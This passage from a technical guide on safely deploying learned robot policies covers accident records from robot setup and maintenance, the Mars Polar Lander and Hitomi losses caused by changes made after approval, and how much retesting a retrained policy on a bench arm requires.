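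A later experiment by the same group weakens both conclusions. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) compared a small neural network that flew a quadrotor alone with one that only corrected the commands of a simple fixed controller. All ten versions of the second design passed verification, against seven of ten for the network alone, and its verified regions were larger on average. It also did better in the manufacturer's simulator. But on the real quadrotor, inside a flight cage, it crashed at both 50 and 100 commands a second, while the network alone completed the course.

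The researchers attribute the crashes to the fixed controller, which relied on an inaccurate model of the drone. They warn that the policies' "real-world validity depends on simulation fidelity". The 1% applies to runs sampled from the simulator, and no calculation extends it to the physical drone. Within one design, a larger verified region was associated with better behaviour, but the region's size was a poor guide for choosing between two designs. The hardware tests were few and demanding, so they cannot establish a failure rate for either design.

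*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound, with a stated confidence, on the difference between an approximate mathematical model and the average response of a detailed simulator with random disturbances. Denser sampling tightens the bound, but the bound does not cover the gap between that simulator and the real machine. Sampling a real arm in the same way would mean driving it fast and close to its limits, which the early stages are meant to postpone. The bound also applies only to the average response, so it does not rule out a single response that injures someone.

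Statistical verification is therefore a strong version of stage 1. Failing it is a good reason to keep a policy off the hardware, but a policy that passes still has to go through the other seven stages.

### Why setup and troubleshooting are dangerous

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker in the United States went into a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which draws on an OSHA accident record, the worker then asked the operator to restart the equipment to see whether the adjustment had worked. The robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the worker moved into one robot's area, and the robot came down and pushed the worker's head onto a jig. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull, and the worker died.

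Two clean cycles are weak evidence about any machine, but here even two hundred would not have shown that the cell was safe to enter, because the worker's own position then changed. The cycles could show that the sensor worked. Nothing in the account suggests that the robot malfunctioned. Its downward movement, which the worker had just watched twice, was probably part of the normal program.

Injury statistics suggest that such work accounts for a large share of robot accidents. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths, 24 of them during maintenance. Seventeen of those records described the task, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Better records may explain part of this increase, since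 the share of records that named the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%.

Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea:

| Phase of work | Share of accidents |
|---|---|
| Operation, mostly abnormal tasks such as removing debris without stopping the robot | 46% |
| Maintenance | 43% |
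| Installation and preparation | 11% |

Installation accounts for a small share of the accidents in this table, but its accident rate per hour could still be high, because a robot spends far less of its life in installation than in operation. The rates can't be calculated because nobody counted the hours that people spent on each kind of work. If maintenance, with 43% of the accidents, took up 5% of the hours, its accident rate per hour would be about 14 times the rate for everything else, or (43 ÷ 5) ÷ (57 ÷ 95). OSHA cites older studies from Sweden and Japan in which many accidents happened during assembly, installation, testing and programming, when people first come within reach of the machine and mistakes in its design first appear.

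In all these phases, somebody looking for a fault often wants to be close to the robot while it moves, but a fence works by keeping people away. The University of Illinois' guidance for research laboratories, *Robotics Safety*, forbids entry during automatic operation. Anyone who has to go in for an inspection must first switch the robot to a mode with reduced speed and full operator control.

Who holds the controls also matters. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old worker who entered a robot's enclosure in December 2024 to clean a sensor. The entrance sensors stopped the robot, but a colleague who did not know anyone was inside reset it from the control panel. Giving the controls to the person inside would have prevented that, but that person could then activate the robot while still within its reach. In 1994, according to OSHA's *Employee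 crushed to death by activated robot*, a worker was holding the robot's controls while he bent over a wheel to check some settings. He apparently activated the robot himself, and it crushed him.

If the robot doesn't need to move, lockout is the best option. The person going in switches off the power, fits a padlock and keeps the key. The lockout has to cover every machine that can reach the spot. Michigan State University has a report on a woman who entered a welding cell without lockout to make minor adjustments. A robot carrying a part from a neighbouring cell struck her head and pinned it against a fixture. If the robot does need to move, the observer can watch through a window or a camera. Anyone who has to be close should use an enabling switch, which permits movement only while the person holds it in its middle position and stops the robot if they let go or grip too hard.

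Lee and colleagues classify the direct cause of 237 of the 369 accidents as unsafe behaviour, a category that includes entering dangerous places. A design fault can also contribute to an accident classified this way. If a sensor inside the fence needs cleaning every day, someone will go inside every day, and moving the sensor outside would reduce the risk more than adding another warning.

This affects how the team handles a failed gate, because somebody goes to find out what happened after every failure. When the bench arm makes an unexplained movement at stage 7, the team is tired, the schedule has just slipped and the fault is still there. The team should always turn off motor power and lock it off before anyone walks up to the arm.

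### When a precaution creates a new condition

The interlock on a machine's door normally prevents the machine from running while somebody is inside, but its switch detects only whether the door is closed. In February 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. The brief account does not explain what started the arm. A lock that keeps the door open, or a reset button that people can press only after checking the interior, would protect a worker in this situation.

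Hanging a humanoid robot from a crane is another sensible precaution against its falling on someone. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) describes a video of a suspended Unitree H1 that swung its limbs uncontrollably until the whole apparatus crashed down, narrowly missing the technicians. Nobody had independently verified the video when Ngo wrote. One suggested explanation is that the robot was running a policy designed for feet in contact with the ground, but no reliable source confirms this.

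The suggested mechanism is plausible. When a standing robot tilts forward, a balancing policy presses the front of the feet against the floor, and the floor pushes the body back. A hanging robot has nothing to press against, so the tilt remains. The policy may then command a larger correction, and the swinging legs rock the body and create new errors. A team can easily test for this by first hanging the robot from a rope in the simulator. On the real robot, the team can run only a simple controller that holds the joints still until the feet carry weight, then start the balancing policy with the feet on the floor and the strap slightly loose.

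The crane also needs checking, because a frame that easily holds a motionless robot may fail when it stops a falling one. If a robot drops 10 cm before the strap tightens, and the strap stretches by 2 cm while stopping it, the average force on the strap is 12 ÷ 2 = 6 times the robot's weight.

The bench arm's own stages introduce such conditions. In stage 2 the program's commands have no effect, so the position error never shrinks. Many controllers add up the error over time to overcome friction, and after ten minutes the total may be large enough to cause a violent movement when somebody connects the motors. Restarting the controller between stages clears the accumulated error.

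Testing without a load can also make an arm rise when someone expects it to stay still. Suppose the program adds enough torque to hold up a 2 kg part at the end of a horizontal 1 m arm, which takes 2 × 9.81 × 1 ≈ 19.6 newton-metres. If the gripper is empty, this extra torque lifts the arm until the position controller balances it. With a controller stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, the arm settles 0.098 radians above the target, or almost 10 cm at the tip. Because a precaution can change the conditions the controller runs under, it helps to check before each stage whether the controller has ever run under those conditions.

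### Letting people back in

Stage 8 usually requires slowing down again. At 1 m/s the bench arm would need to detect a hand from farther away than its own reach, so it runs at full speed only when nobody is near, and at 0.25 m/s or less when people work beside it.

The first contact tests should use a force gauge instead of a person. IBF Solutions distinguishes two kinds of contact in the 2025 standard, one where the robot pushes a body part that can move away and one where it clamps a body part that cannot. The standard's force limits usually matter for broad or padded surfaces, and its pressure limits matter for edges. A push of 100 newtons through a 10 cm² pad produces 10 newtons per square centimetre, and the same push through a 1 cm² corner of a metal part produces 100. The team therefore has to repeat the test with the gripper and the actual part, because a test of the bare arm may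 understate the pressure by a factor of ten.

The test positions should include places where hands do not normally go. In the Korean accidents, 31% of the injuries were to hands and fingers, but 24% were to the head or face and 22% to the neck, shoulders or chest. The bench arm's hazard analysis covered a hand at the tray. A developer who leans over the bench to see why the gripper has missed a part could be struck in the face there, and the team cannot predict an eye injury from the bruise that the same contact leaves on a hand. If the team sees anyone leaning over the bench like this during stage 8, it should disable the motors and reopen the hazard analysis before the next job.

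## Changes after the hardware has been approved

A decision record approves only the combination of machine, program, load, place and people that the team tested. That combination usually changes later, for example when somebody fits a better gripper, the manufacturer releases new firmware, or a developer retrains the policy on last month's failures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and found that changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20%, or about seven, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Only inadequate specifications caused more, at 44%. The analysis dates from 1995 and covers few cases, but HSE's *Out of control* (2003) says that its findings still apply.

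### Which changes cancel an approval

| Change | What the old evidence no longer covers |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Whatever behaviour they set, including protections that rarely operate |
| Firmware | Stopping distance, the response to lost messages, the meaning of status messages |
| Wiring | The direction and identity of each motor and sensor on the cable, and every test run while the cable was wrong |
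| Tool or load | Stopping distance, holding torque, motor temperature, contact pressure |
| New model version | Every trial of the old policy |
| Faster or slower computer | Delay, and any limit counted in commands instead of seconds |
| New place | Who can reach the machine, the camera's view, the network, nearby obstacles |
| New people | How often somebody is within reach, and habits that the tests did not include |

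Some of these changes look like improvements. For example, a faster command rate lets an actuator move faster if the limit applies only to how far it moves per command. A change of users can matter as much as a change of parts, as happened when students used the Therac-20.

Any difference from the record, however small, should cancel the approval without anyone having to judge whether it matters. How much testing is needed to renew the approval is a separate decision that does require judgement. For a replaced cable tie, a line in the log may be enough. A team that makes both decisions at once can easily conclude that a change is too small to mention, so nobody else has a chance to disagree.

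The program that loads the hardware backend can detect a changed file, but a person has to report a new gripper or a repaired cable. Changes to a model that runs on another company's servers are harder to detect, because the supplier may replace the model without telling the team. The team should use such a model only if the supplier lets them keep using a fixed version.

### A wiring repair on Mars Polar Lander

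NASA never heard from its Mars Polar Lander again after it arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander was meant to descend by parachute and then with engines, which had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that it would not tip over. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs signalled contact with the ground.

The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs swung out, about 1,500 m up. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) by JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission, explains how this could have destroyed the lander. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. Engineers had intended it to ignore the sensors until the lander was 40 m above the ground, but that requirement was left out of the software specification. The program therefore recorded the false touchdown and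 kept it. At 40 m it checked whether any sensor was stuck on, but the false signal had ended by then, so the sensors passed. The program would then have shut down the engines because of the stored touchdown.

The lander would have been descending at 13 m/s. Without thrust, and with Martian gravity at about 3.7 m/s², it would have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 m/s

*Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (Casani, 2000) gives the planned speed as 2.4 m/s. For the next lander, engineers corrected the fault with one line of code that resets the stored value.

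A false signal counts as a touchdown if it lasts long enough to produce two readings. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never does, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. For a signal of *t* milliseconds between those limits, the probability is (*t* − 10)/10, so a 12-millisecond signal has a 20% chance. After the loss, engineers deployed the legs of the next lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one test and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the other. In each test, one leg's signal lasted more than 20 milliseconds, which would have been enough by itself to shut down the engines.

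The project had run a test that might have exposed the fault. On 4 June 1998, engineers deployed the legs with the touchdown software running, and no false signal appeared. When technicians pushed up on the footpads, no real signal appeared either, because the sensors were wired incorrectly due to a mistake in a drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and the software registered a touchdown, but nobody repeated the leg deployment.

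The footpad check was a good test of the repair. However, the result of the deployment test was no longer valid after the repair, because the software could not have received any false signals during that test. JPL concludes only that repeating the deployment test "might have detected" the problem. That caution seems right, because the engines would have shut down in the repeat only if it had continued to the simulated 40 m mark.

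Premature shutdown remains the most probable cause, but it is unproven because the project had decided, to save money, not to transmit data during the descent. JPL found "compelling evidence" for the shutdown but listed six other plausible failures, including a landing site too rough to survive. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) concludes that nobody can know whether the lander got as far as using its descent engines, but that if it did, they almost certainly shut down too early.

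Reviewers had considered this failure before the landing. A fault tree included it, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. An engineer discovered the fault by accident while testing the next lander, after pressing a touchdown button too soon, letting go, and seeing the engines shut down anyway.

### Six minus signs on Hitomi

Hitomi, an X-ray satellite, broke up on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch. The Japanese space agency's *Hitomi Experience Report* (JAXA, 2016) traces the loss to a false measurement of rotation, after which the thrusters fired with the wrong parameters.

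The parameters were wrong because Hitomi, while in orbit, had extended a boom with an X-ray camera at its end. This moved the satellite's centre of mass and made it harder to turn. On 25 February, JAXA and its operations contractor decided to update the thruster settings as well, using the thrusters' actual performance. The plans written before launch did not include this update.

The contractor used two programs. The first calculated a table of 24 numbers that determined how long each of four thrusters should fire for a requested turn in either direction about each of three axes. An operator then typed these numbers into the second program, which produced the file for the satellite. The first program marked turns in the negative direction with minus signs, but the numbers entered into the second all had to be positive. The operator had used both programs before but had never done this task,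 and did not know that the minus signs had to be removed. As a result, the operator entered six of the 12 nonzero numbers with the wrong sign.

Suppose the satellite needs a push of 10 newton-metre-seconds in the negative direction about its long axis. The coefficient is 0.135 seconds per newton-metre-second, so thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 1.35 seconds. To save fuel, the software also subtracts the smallest of the four firing times from all of them.

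| Thruster | Correct firing time | With the minus signs | After the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 s |
| 2 | 1.35 s | −1.35 s | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 s |
| 4 | 1.35 s | −1.35 s | 0 |

Thrusters 1 and 3 turn the satellite in the positive direction, so the push was the right size but in the wrong direction. Requests for a positive turn still worked, so a quick test in that direction would have passed. A check that rejected negative numbers would have caught the error immediately.

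The error went unnoticed because nobody simulated these parameters before sending them. Simulations before launch had covered thruster control only up to the extension of the boom, since the later settings depended on the actual pressure in the fuel tank. The contractor had a suitable simulator in February, and one operator orally asked another to run it, but did not explain that the thruster parameters had changed and needed checking. The contractor was busy that day, partly because of this unplanned job. No procedure required anyone to show a simulation result before the upload, and JAXA ordered it without noticing that the check was missing. The parameters were uploaded on 28 February.

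Hitomi's thruster settings did no visible harm for 27 days. In normal operation, the spacecraft turned by changing the speed of internal wheels, so those 27 days were no evidence that the settings were correct.

On 26 March, after a turn towards a new target, the software was re-estimating the error in its gyroscopes using a star tracker, a camera that determines orientation from the stars. The estimate normally started high and settled as readings arrived. This time the star tracker apparently stopped providing readings almost at once, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software calculated a rotation that did not exist, and the wheels turned the satellite to cancel it. At that rate, the calculated and actual orientations differ by 1 degree in less than three minutes. The software was set to reject star tracker readings that differed from its calculated orientation by more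 than 1 degree, so it ignored the correct readings when they returned. It did not use the sun sensor as a check.

The real rotation, one turn in about 17 hours, was harmless in itself, but in the wrong orientation the magnetic coils that normally slowed the wheels did not work properly. After about six hours the wheels reached their limit, and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters to stop rotation and face the sun. The thrusters instead spun it faster until the solar panels and the boom broke off.

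JAXA received no data after 10:04 that morning, a few minutes before the thrusters fired, so this last step is a reconstruction. It is convincing because a simulation with the uploaded parameters produced the same runaway spin. That result also confirms that running the simulator in February could have revealed the error.

The change had disabled a protection that normal work did not use. The equivalent for the bench arm would be a wrong number in the watchdog's settings. The arm could complete a thousand jobs without anyone noticing the error, so any change that affects a protection should be followed by a test that triggers that protection.

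JAXA now requires operators, as a rule, to use parameters verified before launch, and to test any others on a simulator or an equivalent before sending them. NASA's *SWE-193* similarly requires acceptance tests for uploaded data that affects software behavior. Even a small parameter file should be tested as a program would be.

### Renewing the approval for a heavier gripper and a retrained policy

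These two losses suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. Compare the new configuration with the record, item by item, including things that no file contains, such as the tool's weight and the cables.
2. For each difference, find the hazards, protections and tests that depended on the old value. Include old tests that the change has shown to be invalid.
3. Repeat those tests, ending with the complete new combination.
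4. Keep the old version ready until the new one has proved itself in use.

Two rules in NASA's *Software Testing Activity Overview* fit the middle steps. Projects must run regression tests, which check that a change has not introduced defects into previously working software, and test every software requirement that traces to a hazard.

Suppose the bench arm has passed all eight stages. A learned policy chooses its movements, and the arm moves at 1 m/s when nobody is in reach and at 0.25 m/s when people are nearby. The team then fits a gripper that is 1 kg heavier and retrains the policy to use it.

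The effective mass at the tip rises from 4 to 5 kg. Brakes that slowed 4 kg at 5 m/s² exert a force of 20 newtons, so they slow 5 kg at only 4 m/s². With the 200 ms delay, the stopping distance from full speed becomes

0.2 × 1 + 1²/(2 × 4) = 0.325 m

The limit at stage 7 was 30 cm, so the arm fails it before anyone has run the new policy. Reducing the top speed to 0.9 m/s shortens the distance to about 28 cm.

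At 0.25 m/s the arm stops in 5.8 cm, slightly more than the 5.6 cm allowed. The team may raise this limit only if the hazard analysis supports it. The stop takes 0.26 seconds, in which a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 52.5 cm. Adding the arm's 5.8 cm gives 58.3 cm, the distance at which the sensor has to detect the hand. It detects the hand at 60 cm, so the new limit is acceptable, though the margin has shrunk from 4.4 cm to 1.7 cm.

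The extra weight also adds 9.8 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder when the arm is horizontal. If nobody updates the torque that the program adds to support the load, the tip will sag by 4.9 cm with a controller stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian. The arm carries parts 5 cm above the bench, so they would clear it by only about 1 mm. Correcting this means changing another parameter, which also belongs in the new record.

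| Difference | What depended on the old version | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper mass | Stopping distance, carrying height, motor temperature | Stops at each speed, including downward movements; height with a part; longest hold |
| Gripper design | The spring that holds a part without power; contact pressure | Cut the power with a part held; press on a force gauge with the gripper and part |
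| Support torque | The arm's position when it starts and when it is empty | First command with motor power off, then a slow start without a part |
| Policy file | All 300 jobs at stage 6 | Simulation with the new mass, logged commands with outputs disconnected, then 300 new jobs |
| Time per computation | The delay used in every stopping calculation | Measure from camera image to movement |

The team can skip the hardware-in-the-loop tests of stage 3 if the drive, the safety controller and their settings are unchanged. If the safety controller stores the tool's weight, a change in that weight changes its settings, and the team needs to repeat the tests.

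It makes sense to test the gripper first with simple, hand-written movements. If the arm overshoots during these tests, the policy cannot be the cause. But Liu and Thapa Magar's results showed that separate tests are not enough, so the final 300 jobs have to use the new gripper and the new policy together.

Undoing the change also means restoring the old gripper and the old policy together, because nobody has tested the old policy with the new gripper. Hitomi's operators would have had the same problem if they had restored their earlier settings, which no longer matched the satellite after its boom was extended. The team should store the old gripper with the old policy and configuration, and label them all with the same decision number. Refitting the gripper is itself a change, so the team should run a stop test and a grip test before the next job.

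### When the policy changes every week

If a full retest of the bench arm takes three days, a team that retrains its policy once a year will hardly notice the delay, but one that retrains every Monday would spend most of its time testing. Learned policies improve with new data, so it is reasonable to want frequent updates.

The best argument for partial retesting is that many test results do not depend on the policy. The hazard analysis already assumed that the software might send any command, and the brakes stop the arm in the same distance whichever policy was running. Repeating those tests after every update adds little information. Requiring a full retest each time can make the machine less safe, because the team may postpone a needed correction, or save up ten changes and then be unable to tell which one caused a fault. Testing also brings people close to the machine, which is when many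 accidents happen.

NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) calls for repeating tests after a revision to hardware or software "unless clear rationale exists for not doing so". The lander project itself provides a good example of reduced retesting. Shortly before shipment to the launch site, engineers found ten cracked diodes in three electronics units. They repaired the units and gave them a shortened check, with vibration along one axis and two temperature cycles. Then they reinstalled the units and tested every function of the complete lander.

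The main argument against partial retesting is that retraining can change a policy's behavior on tasks the new data didn't cover. When a programmer edits one function, a reviewer can trace what calls it, but retraining may alter millions of parameters at once. A policy that has learned to pick up red parts may have become worse at picking up blue ones. Having added data only about red parts is therefore a weak reason to skip retesting with blue ones.

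Replaying old recordings takes little effort but only partly tests a new policy. The team feeds recorded camera images to the new policy and compares its commands with those of the old one. Large differences show where to test. Close agreement is less informative, because on the real arm each command changes the next image, and small differences can lead the new policy into situations that the recordings do not contain.

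A short series of new jobs will catch large faults but may miss smaller ones. A policy that fails in 4% of jobs passes 60 in a row with probability

0.96⁶⁰ ≈ 0.09

so the hour of testing catches such a policy about 91% of the time. With 50 updates a year, of which one in ten is this bad, about one bad policy would get through every two years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure can do. It may be tolerable if the arm drops a part from 5 cm, but not if it can break somebody's hand. The count of clean jobs also restarts at zero with each update.

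Small changes can also add up. If each update lengthens the policy's computing time by 3%, nobody will object to any one update, but after 20 the computing time will have grown by 81%. *Human Factors case studies*, a collection of incident summaries, warns that older equipment has sometimes been changed step by step without any thought to how the changes would interact. The team should therefore compare each new policy with the last one that passed a full retest, rather than with the version just before it.

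Partial retesting is defensible for the bench arm if the protections do not depend on the policy and keep the worst remaining harm slight whatever the policy commands. The team also has to know exactly what changed, and for each skipped test the record should give a reason that somebody other than the policy's developer has accepted. An acceptable reason for skipping the watchdog test is that the drive and its settings are identical, so the earlier result still applies. The small size of a change is not an acceptable reason, because a dangerous change can be as small as six minus signs. JPL adds that senior management should hear about departures from full testing, which for the arm means the lab manager who accepts the risk.

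Each update should still go through a short run of complete jobs on the real arm, including the situations that caused trouble before. A full retest should take place after a fixed number of updates, or sooner if the comparison with the last fully tested policy shows a clear difference. NASA also advises keeping test plans up to date as requirements change. For example, last year's list of difficult situations may not include the parts the arm handles now.

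Partial retesting is not enough for a learned system that is itself a protection, such as a camera model that detects people and stops the arm. Partial retesting is acceptable for the policy because the protections stay the same, but retraining this model changes one of them. The model therefore needs the full set of detection and stopping tests after every update. If the team can't run all of these tests that often, it should update the model less often or use a conventional sensor instead.
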